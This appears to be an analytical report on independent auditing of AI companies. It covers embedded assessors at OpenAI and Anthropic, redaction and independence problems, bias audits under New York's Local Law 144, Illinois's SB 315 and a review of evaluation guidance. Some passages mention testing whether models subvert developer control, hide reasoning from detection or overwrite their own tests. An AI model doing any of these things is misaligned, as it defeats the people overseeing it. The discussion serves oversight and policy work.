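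Assessors who can talk freely to staff may learn about problems that no document mentions. NPR reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

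The restrictions have a plausible security rationale, since six weeks of unrestricted access to internal messages would expose much that is unrelated to alignment tests. But they still seriously limit an auditor who wants to learn about the company as well as its models. An employee who thinks the monitoring is inadequate will hesitate to say so if the company must be told about the conversation first.

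#### Redaction and the right to publish

The new terms are more open than OpenAI's earlier ones, which the company excerpted in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Those contracts required outside testers to get OpenAI's written approval before any publication. The outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement were both confidential, so an assessor could not explain what it had agreed to.

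Under the 2026 agreements, companies can remove information but have less control over conclusions. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's findings. According to Apollo's statement, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

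Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. These may be the most dangerous models to leave unexamined, if Apollo's argument is right. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of two reports it published on 5 November, shows how redaction can work in practice. The report examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. In response, METR published a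 table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The table shows readers how much is missing, which an ordinary company report would not. Readers still can't judge the evidence for themselves. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw the same material might have reached a different conclusion. Redaction is a bigger problem in a case like this than when an auditor is checking a simple fact, such as whether a monitor was switched on.

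METR's other report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gives some evidence that an assessor can publish unwelcome findings. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a statement that a company with full control over the text would have been tempted to remove.

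#### Delay

Companies also want time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. OpenAI asked assessors for this in principles it issued in September, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* accordingly provide for "responsible disclosure periods". A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, but there is much less reason to delay a finding that a company's tests are poor or that it ignored its own policy.

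Even without a formal delay, publication can be slow compared with the pace of development. METR published its verdict on the July models about 16 weeks after the date it refers to. The verdict was still useful for judging Anthropic's own report, but it came too late to influence how the company used those models during the summer.

#### Payment and independence

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays Accenture for its work as an embedded evaluator but says that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. Making payment independent of the results prevents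 a company from directly rewarding favourable findings, but assessors still have an incentive to please a client who decides whether they get another contract.

Anthropic's criteria for independent evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally, but dependence can take other forms. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

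The point about authority is the strongest of these, and the comparison with bank supervisors fails here because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The same point applies to OpenAI, which has to approve each member of Transluce's team and, according to Transluce, can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The point about social ties is harder to assess. Few people can evaluate frontier models, and most of them know each other, so a rule as strict as the accountants' might exclude everyone who is qualified. METR's public disagreement over the warning threshold is modest evidence that its ties have not stopped it from speaking openly.

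Goodfire's assignment looks the least like an audit. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve their models, and Mowshowitz remarks that this resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders little assurance because nobody has asked Goodfire to judge anything on the public's behalf.

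METR's work at Anthropic seems to come closest to AAL-2, at least on automated research, because it combines internal data with a judgement about the company's own risk report. The OpenAI pilots are nearer to AAL-1. They give deeper access than outside testers used to get, but each covers only one part of the company's work, and OpenAI chooses the material. None of these arrangements could rule out deliberate deception.

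#### Criteria for risks that nobody can measure well

Even with better access, auditors need criteria to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't usually make standardised claims that someone could check, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Under these conditions, an auditor's verdict is one expert's opinion. Cotra would rather have the evidence published, so that many researchers can argue about it and standards can develop.

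Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising each assessment around the developer's stated safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. Apollo's pilot with OpenAI follows this design. Its four claims are that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that it hasn't occurred during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

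The claim about internal use is fairly close to an ordinary audit criterion. Apollo can search the records and report what it found, what was missing from the records, and how many attempts its search would probably have missed. The claim about detectable reasoning is much further from an ordinary criterion, because testing it requires examples of reasoning that may be undetectable. Cotra's objection therefore applies more strongly to some claims than others, and auditors could reasonably give firm opinions on some claims and publish only evidence and arguments on others. That would require companies to redact less than Anthropic did in October.

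### Three ways for third-party assessment to go wrong

Companies and legislators were proposing various kinds of outside assessment when the Center for Democracy and Technology published *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* in September 2026. The paper warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

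An assessment misses important sources of risk if it examines the wrong object, such as the hiring tool's model without the text extractor or the recruiters. Brundage and colleagues similarly ask auditors of frontier AI companies to cover hardware and management as well as models.

The warning about neglected harms applies to the arrangements at OpenAI. The first assessments there concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, would also cover deliberate misuse, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. It makes sense to start a pilot with a narrow subject, and the chosen one is very serious. But a company that passes an audit of a reinforcement learning run should not present itself as generally safe, because that audit does not help people whom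 a chatbot has encouraged to harm themselves.

An assessment protects the company more than the public if the company gains a reputation for openness while the terms prevent assessors from reporting what matters. The easiest safeguard is to publish the terms. Transluce plans to document the conditions of its pilot according to AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for minimum operating conditions, much as Audit Cards record the context of an evaluation. Readers could then see that OpenAI approved the staff, chose the material and barred results on internal models, and could give the report less weight.

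## What laws and certifiable standards require

Advice on testing usually becomes an obligation in stages. A legislature passes a general requirement, such as evaluating a model or auditing a hiring tool. A standard, code or regulation then defines how to meet it, and a regulator or certifier checks whether the company complied.

The EU's AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk and requires it to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but doesn't specify whether a recall of 75% is appropriate. It leaves such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Regulators presume that a vendor who follows these standards complies with the Act, and vendors of hiring tools can check their own compliance without an outside assessor. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. In November 2025,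 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for hiring tools from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because companies had no standards to follow.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found a similar difficulty in OpenAI's blueprint for a US federal law. It argues that the blueprint's most important duties, including third-party audits, depend on earlier steps that OpenAI didn't spell out. An auditor can't, for example, check a company against an undefined threshold.

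Five instruments show how much the demands vary:

| Instrument | What someone has to test or audit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The most capable general-purpose models | Duty in force, code voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Voluntary |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Differences in how hiring tools select by sex and race | In force |
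| Illinois SB 315 | Whether large frontier developers follow the act and their own safety frameworks | Audits start in 2028 |
| White House accord | Whether six companies' safety controls work | Voluntary |

### The EU's code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

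The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet this duty. Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the model gets 30% of the questions right. The result lacks internal validity if a bug cut off half the answers. It lacks external validity if the test consisted of single questions, because a real attacker could work with the model for weeks. It lacks reproducibility if nobody saved the prompts.

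Under the appendix, evaluators should also try as hard to elicit a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would. They need suitable qualifications, time and access. The developer must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable while so few people can do this work, but a company that starts looking late or offers poor terms is more likely to qualify for it.

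Appendix 3 names no benchmark, sample size or pass mark. Developers set their own risk thresholds and justify them in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This flexibility makes sense because any benchmark named in the code would soon be saturated. But one company can claim validity for a test with 50 questions and another for a test with 5,000, and the AI Office has to judge whether each is good enough. Technical guides like NIST AI 800-2 could help it decide, though the code doesn't require anyone to follow them.

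Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Refusing doesn't exempt a company from Article 55, but the company then has to show in another way that its testing is adequate.

### Certifying a process and testing a product

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. An organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct faults. One control in its annex is to define and document how the organisation verifies and validates its AI systems. The standard doesn't specify which tests to run or what results are acceptable.

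To certify a company, auditors review its documents and then check whether staff do what the documents say. Under ISO's general rules for management systems, a certificate lasts three years, and auditors check the company at least once a year in between. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers, including what their auditors need to know about AI.

Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool applies for a certificate. Under the vendor's procedure, staff measure recall on 1,000 held-out applications before each release, and a named manager approves the release if recall is at least 70%. The auditors pick three recent releases and find recalls of 74%, 75% and 78%, each with a signed approval. They also find a risk register and minutes of regular meetings about complaints, and the vendor gets its certificate.

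A testing laboratory then takes 500 CVs that the tool shortlists and rearranges each into two columns without changing a word. The tool now shortlists only 310 of them, so it rejects 38% of these applicants because of the layout alone. The tool would fail any sensible product standard, but the certifier made no mistake, because the vendor followed its procedure. The vendor missed the problem because its test set contained hardly any two-column CVs.

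The certificate is still some evidence of how the vendor will handle faults. A certified vendor has to investigate and correct them, so it should have someone responsible for the text extractor and a way of checking the repair. A start-up without a certificate might have a better tool but no such process. Buyers should ask what the certificate covers, since its scope can be a single product or office. They should also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the vendor lists the controls it left out and explains why.

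Some newer schemes combine both kinds of check. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and AIUC (a company with its own standard for AI agents). It pairs a SOC 2 examination (an accountant's report on controls such as data security) with technical tests that assessors run on the agents every quarter. Frequent retesting suits products whose underlying model may change several times during the life of an ISO certificate.

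### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied law that requires algorithm audits. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

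#### What the audit measures

The audit's main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = (selection rate of a group)/(selection rate of the most selected group)

The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. An invented example shows why the combinations matter:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 300 | 60 | 20% | 0.83 |
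| White women | 100 | 24 | 24% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 24 | 24% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.42 |

The tool selects 84 of the 400 men (21%) and 34 of the 200 women (17%), which gives women a ratio of 0.81. The totals for white and Black applicants match those for men and women, so Black applicants also have a ratio of 0.81. Both ratios satisfy the four-fifths rule, and only the figures that combine sex and race show how badly the tool treats Black women.

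Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a much wider gap near the top of the list, where most employers choose whom to interview. The hiring tool put 12% of the men and 7% of the women in its top 100, a ratio of 0.58. Suppose that 315 of the 600 men (52.5%) and 185 of the 400 women (46.3%) scored above the median, a ratio of 0.88. If the vendor sold the product as a scoring tool and left the cut-off to employers, its published audit could report 0.88 for the same scores.

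Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.42 and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants might sue under ordinary discrimination law. The required calculations also leave out age and disability, and they don't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

#### What researchers and the Comptroller found

In a study reported by Lucas Wright and colleagues in 2024, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 95% of employers with no audit report that the students could find didn't necessarily break the law, because some don't use such tools and others use them in ways it doesn't cover. The researchers used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

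The scope of the law causes much of this uncertainty. It applies when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or override conclusions that people reached in other ways. An employer whose tool cuts 1,000 applications to 100 for recruiters to read is clearly covered, but one whose recruiters read all 1,000 and treat the tool's ranking as one consideration among many can decide for itself that the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone.

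In a study published in 2024, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the audits. They concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it did not make clear who counts as an independent auditor. Auditors also had difficulty getting the data they needed.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. It had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

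Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce this law. An applicant who never received a notice doesn't know that software ranked the application, so has no reason to complain. Publishing a low ratio also gives useful evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer, a risk the employer avoids by not publishing. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. In theory, a year of violations could cost an employer more than $500,000, but the fines are a weak deterrent because the city hardly ever checks for violations.

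These findings are better evidence about scope and enforcement than about the value of the audit. If the city required every employer with an automated hiring tool to register it, inspectors could at least see which employers had not published an audit.

### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It requires an annual independent audit of every large frontier developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Law firm Latham & Watkins' analysis, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), notes that neither California nor New York requires anything equivalent. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 1 January 2028.

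From the same date, each large developer has to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which is the duty auditors will mostly check. The framework has to describe, among other things, the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of third-party assessors, its security for model weights, and how it incorporates standards and best practices. When the developer releases a new model, it also has to publish summaries of its risk assessments in a machine-readable format.

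The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with these requirements. Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to run a 200-question test on each new model and add safeguards if the model scores above 60%. The auditor would check that staff ran the test, recorded the score and acted on it. If the model scored 55% only because staff tried one plain prompt, the developer may still have complied. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail and could raise the problem there, but the act doesn't require anyone to rerun the test or judge its validity. In this respect, the audit is closer to an ISO certification than to a product test.

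Voluntary guidance can become binding through these frameworks. A developer that promises in its framework to follow NIST AI 800-2 and then doesn't can be fined. That gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible, since a promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise of "five trials per item, with confidence intervals". Published audits could counteract this a little if buyers and journalists compare the companies' commitments.

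The act is more specific about the auditor. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. The developer has to give auditors all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but it can make them read the material on site and forbid them to take notes. The auditors' report has to name the people involved, describe the method and the information they reviewed, and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

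Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI had to negotiate terms like these with the companies. Illinois developers can't refuse them, but the redactions remain a weakness, since even the state's attorney general has an explicit right only to the report "with redactions". The penalties are also small, at no more than $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. By comparison, a 3% fine under the EU's AI Act would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue.

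### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models in training and in use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

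The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same date. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

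This means companies will hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. An auditor who arrives early can help make the standards checkable, for instance by asking how anyone would know whether a monitor covers every copy of a model. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging their own work.

Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who can carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would profit from stricter rules on who qualifies, but the criticism is accurate. Illinois's SB 315 at least bans financial interests and says what a report has to contain.

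The accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audits. SB 315 lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead if a state agency has designated it as equivalent. One condition is that the federal document requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, which a voluntary agreement with no rules for auditors would almost certainly not meet. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a part on independent verification but is only a discussion draft.

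### Accrediting auditors

Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, assess the certifiers that audit companies. They use international standards, including ISO/IEC 42006 for certifiers that audit AI management systems. A firm can issue certificates without accreditation, so buyers need to look for the accreditation body's name as well as the certifier's.

Neither Local Law 144 nor SB 315 requires an accredited auditor. SB 315 requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and to follow generally accepted standards. The developer initially decides whether a candidate qualifies. Auditors therefore face a more formal check when a company voluntarily seeks an accredited ISO certificate than when the law requires an audit.

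The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered three ways to fill this gap: certifying individual professionals, certifying audit methods and accrediting firms. It favoured starting with professionals, through a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills they need, because the technical standards needed for the other two options were still immature. The roadmap counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, but independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of this market. It projected growth to over £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to adopting AI.

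That order is reasonable, since an accreditation body can't assess whether a firm follows a method the field hasn't agreed on. But a code of ethics won't show whether someone can find a flaw in a test of a frontier model. The roadmap is also a policy paper with no legal force, and the government's website now labels it a publication of the previous government.

*Ecosystem Requirements*, from the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, warns that a credential could artificially limit the supply of evaluators if it is too strict or too few bodies control it. It suggests that openness about an audit's methods and goals may be the most important check on quality. Credentials can also be specialised. One existing scheme trains auditors to assess AI systems for risks to people with disabilities, which the New York audits do not cover.

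The case for accreditation is therefore stronger for well-defined tasks, such as calculating impact ratios and auditing management systems, because an examiner could test whether someone does them correctly. Judging whether a frontier model might undermine human control is not well defined, and Desai notes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each lack some of the expertise it requires. A licence for that work based on today's methods could exclude the people most likely to improve those methods.

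### Evaluations presented as standards

Calls for AI standards can sound like a neutral alternative to political argument. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that in practice companies and officials often present evaluations as if they were standards, and that this hides decisions about policy. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A technical standard earns its authority from a procedure in which experts and affected groups reach a consensus, usually through a recognised body.
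2. In other industries, people agree on a standard first and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it.
3. In AI, developers and researchers release evaluations without such a procedure, and there is little agreement about which ones are suitable.
4. Every evaluation contains policy choices, such as whose harms count and which languages and cultures to include.
5. Describing evaluations in the language of standards makes those choices look like settled technical matters. It also makes the companies that wrote them look like experts on subjects such as child safety and elections.
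6. Authority therefore moves away from public institutions and towards companies that are judging products they sell.

New York's audits support the fourth step. In the example above, the seemingly minor choice to compare scores at the median raised the ratio from 0.58 to 0.88. The city made that choice in a public rule after taking comments, but a vendor that designs its own fairness benchmark can make it without telling anyone.

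The last step is harder to establish, because Abdu and Jacobs rely mainly on statements by companies and agencies and don't show that any legislature would have acted differently if people had used other words. They cite, for example, Senate testimony in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI testing was in its infancy compared with aircraft and car testing, and that measurement needed funding before a testing regime could work. They read this as a case for delaying regulation and putting technical experts from industry at the centre. The testimony may have had that effect, but its premise was also true. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which doesn't sell AI products, likewise calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

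When proper standards require every vendor to calculate a result in the same way, no vendor can pick the most flattering method, and buyers can compare the results. Standards bodies can also draw on expertise that legislatures lack, and can revise a standard without a new law. Abdu and Jacobs accept that well-made standards should be part of governing AI in the long run. They want standards to be agreed before evaluations begin, and they want the public and experts in the relevant harms, as well as AI experts, to have a say in them. They also warn that powerful firms have sometimes backed complicated standards that burden their rivals, and that since about the 1980s private consortia have sped up standard-setting by leaving out other interests.

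Agreeing on standards first may not always be possible, because the people writing them need results from trial evaluations to learn which methods work. It would be more practical to decide the method and the threshold separately. A standards body is well placed to decide how to calculate an impact ratio and how many applicants the calculation needs. Elected officials, whom voters can remove, should decide how low a ratio the law tolerates and which employers it covers.

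## Comparing and merging the guidance

Before a standards body can settle on a method, its members have to find out where the existing guidance agrees. The employer with the hiring tool has the same problem on a smaller scale. It might start with NIST AI 800-2, the International Network's guide, a benchmark checklist and a reporting template. These overlap a lot but use different terms for the same things. An employer that followed each separately would do some of the work four times.

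Researchers and governments have tried several ways of combining guidance documents. Some match the documents against each other in a table, or collect them systematically and sort their recommendations into a framework. Others ask a panel of experts to vote on the practices, or have an official body draft a text that all its members can accept.

### Mapping one document onto another

A mapping table lists ideas down the side and documents across the top. Part of one for three of the documents covered so far might look like this:

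| Idea | NIST AI 800-2 | The Network's guide | *Evaluation Cards* |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the purpose of the test | Practice 1.1 | Section B.1 | "Goals & Context" |
| Choose a benchmark | Practice 1.2 | Section B.2 | Part of "Goals & Context" |
| Adjust prompts and settings | "Performance optimisation" | "Capability elicitation" | "Mitigations / Adaptations" |
| Report the results | Third part | No section of its own | "Reporting & Publication" |

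From this table, the employer can see that three names refer to much the same activity, and that anyone who relies on the Network's guide will need another source of advice on reporting.

A full row shows that the documents cover the same subject, but they may still disagree about it. For example, a row labelled "test environment" would have ticks for both the Princeton researchers, who want benchmarks that change from run to run, and Zhu and colleagues, who want frozen test environments.

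*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides an evaluation into seven parts rather than a sequence of steps: the target, the task, the evaluated subject, the inputs, the evaluation instance (how someone judges an answer), the measurement and the analysis of results. It uses existing terms where possible, but separates annotators, who label the test data beforehand, from evaluators, who judge the system's answers, because papers often call both groups annotators. This distinction matters when merging advice, because a recommendation to report agreement between annotators could refer to the answer key in one paper and to the scores in another.

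### A systematic review of 52 papers

The appendix to *Evaluation Cards* compares guidance on a larger scale through a systematic review, in which researchers decide how they will find and select documents before they start. The reviewers registered a protocol, searched two databases on 1 June 2025, and accepted suggestions from experts until the end of that year.

| Source | Documents found | Left after screening titles |
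|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 612 | 42 |
| Google Scholar | 50 | 15 |
| Elicit, an AI research tool | 50 | 10 |
| Experts' suggestions | 27 | 27 |
| Citations in other papers | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 748 | 103 |

The reviewers then read the 103 documents in full and removed 48: 24 were too narrow, ten dated from before 2020, seven were irrelevant, six were blog posts or similar items, and one was in Chinese, which the reviewers couldn't read. After they removed three duplicates, 52 papers remained. These include the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, Miller's paper on error bars and the TRIPOD+AI guideline. NIST AI 800-2 and the Network's guide appeared too late to be included, and the review doesn't cover the newer literature on testing agents.

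The sample depends heavily on whom the reviewers knew. Experts and citations supplied 36 of the 103 papers the reviewers read in full. All 36 had passed the first screening, compared with 7% of the arXiv results. Experts naturally suggest relevant papers, but the reviewers acknowledge that this favours well-known work. Anka Reuel and David Manheim, who co-wrote the review, also have work of their own among the 52. The Google Scholar search did little to correct this bias, because the reviewers took the 50 newest of more than 100,000 results rather than the most relevant.

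The 52 papers come from a fairly narrow group of countries. Half have a corresponding author in the United States, and only one has one in the southern hemisphere, in Argentina. Most papers are written for developers (73%), followed by auditors (25%) and policymakers (23%). Only one is written for people who use AI systems.

#### Sorting 730 items

The reviewers extracted 730 items from these papers. An item is any statement that recommends a practice, warns against one or sets a condition, so calling every item a recommendation is slightly misleading. Of the 730 items, 18% describe a challenge, and 14% only distinguish categories, such as kinds of audit.

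Two reviewers labelled each item in six ways, including the stage of work it concerns and the goal it serves, and a third settled disagreements. To measure agreement on labels where an item could have only one, the paper uses Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

One label recorded whether an item concerned evaluation, audit, governance or something else. The reviewers chose the same one 96.7% of the time. Because 82% of the items concern evaluation, two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 69% of the time. Correcting for this gives a kappa of (0.967 − 0.686)/(1 − 0.686), or 0.895. Agreement on the other five kinds of label ranged from 0.865 to 0.964, using a related measure where an item could have several labels. By convention, anything above 0.81 counts as almost perfect.

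These figures are surprisingly high for such subjective decisions. By comparison, agreement between reviewers averaged 0.52 in the review of 445 benchmarks. The codebook, which GPT-5.2 drafted and a reviewer then corrected, may explain why. Its instructions are to flag a label if it seems wrong, but not if another label would also be reasonable. According to the paper, the two reviewers worked independently, yet this instruction makes sense only if a reviewer could see an existing label. If so, the figures would partly measure how rarely one person objected to another's choice. They also don't measure whether two people reading the same paper would have extracted the same items from it.

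#### What the papers emphasise and neglect

An item could belong to several stages of work, so the percentages in this table add up to more than 100%.

| Stage or topic | Items | Share of the 730 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency | 320 | 44% |
| Test design | 186 | 25% |
| Scope and objectives | 176 | 24% |
| Metrics and rubrics | 160 | 22% |
| Reliability and validity | 154 | 21% |
| Safety and responsible use | 91 | 12% |
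| Reproducibility and operations | 85 | 12% |
| Data and scenarios | 81 | 11% |
| Human evaluation | 63 | 9% |
| Robustness and stress tests | 43 | 6% |
| Monitoring after release | 39 | 5% |
| Instrumentation | 15 | 2% |

(Some of these differ slightly from the percentages printed in the paper, which don't always match its counts.)

Reporting has more than eight times as many items as monitoring. The reviewers conclude that the field sees weaknesses in evaluation as failures of disclosure rather than of practice. This may be right, but advice about reporting, such as publishing evaluation settings, is also easier to write than useful advice about monitoring, which requires experience of a system in use. The reporting label is also broad, so a recommendation to publish confidence intervals, for instance, would count under both reporting and reliability.

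Only 15 items cover instrumentation, meaning the logging, software and technical set-up behind a test. Faults there can ruin a result, as when a length limit cuts off a model's answers or an agent can overwrite its own tests. Instrumentation would probably be better represented if the review had included guidance on agents, for which the set-up is a large part of the work. Monitoring may also be underrepresented because the database searches used words such as "evaluation" and "audit", whereas papers about deployed systems often refer to incidents or drift.

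The counts for goals are even more uneven. Transparency and accountability were a goal of 568 items (78%), compared with 66 (9%) for fairness and 18 (2%) for privacy. The civil rights groups that objected to NIST's draft could make much the same complaint about the wider literature. Elicitation was the main theme of only seven items, so the Network filled a gap by giving more detail on it.

The reviewers also found that 533 items (73%) concern more than one stage, and inferred that evaluation quality depends on how the stages interact. For example, an improved metric won't help an evaluator who has chosen the wrong objective. The inference is plausible, but the percentage is weak evidence for it because reviewers were told in the codebook to expect multiple labels.

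### Fitting the results into a framework

To turn the sorted items into a structure that an evaluator could follow, the reviewers used "best fit" synthesis, a method from health research. Researchers start with an existing framework, fit the evidence to it where they can, and revise it to accommodate the rest. This is faster than creating categories from scratch, and people who know the earlier frameworks can still recognise the result.

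Thirteen papers presented a framework of some kind, and seven of these dealt with the stages or needs of an evaluation. One of the seven, the benchmark checklist by Bean and colleagues, appeared after the database search and joined the review on an expert's recommendation. The reviewers combined the recurring elements into 11 categories and recorded how well each framework covered them:

| Category | Covered fully | Partly | Not at all |
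|---|---|---|---|
| Initial design tasks | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Goals and context | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Construct | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Development | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Validity in context | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Results and explainability | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Metrics | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Running the evaluation | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Lifecycle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reporting results | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Publishing results | 2 | 2 | 3 |

All seven frameworks fully cover design and development. Only BetterBench, a framework for assessing benchmarks, fully covers the lifecycle, including who maintains a test and when it becomes obsolete. An evaluator who followed only one of the others could build a sound benchmark but have no plan for when every model scores nearly 100% on it.

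After feedback from experts, the reviewers merged the 11 categories into five stages. They also worded 32 items for a later expert vote:

| Stage | Examples | Items |
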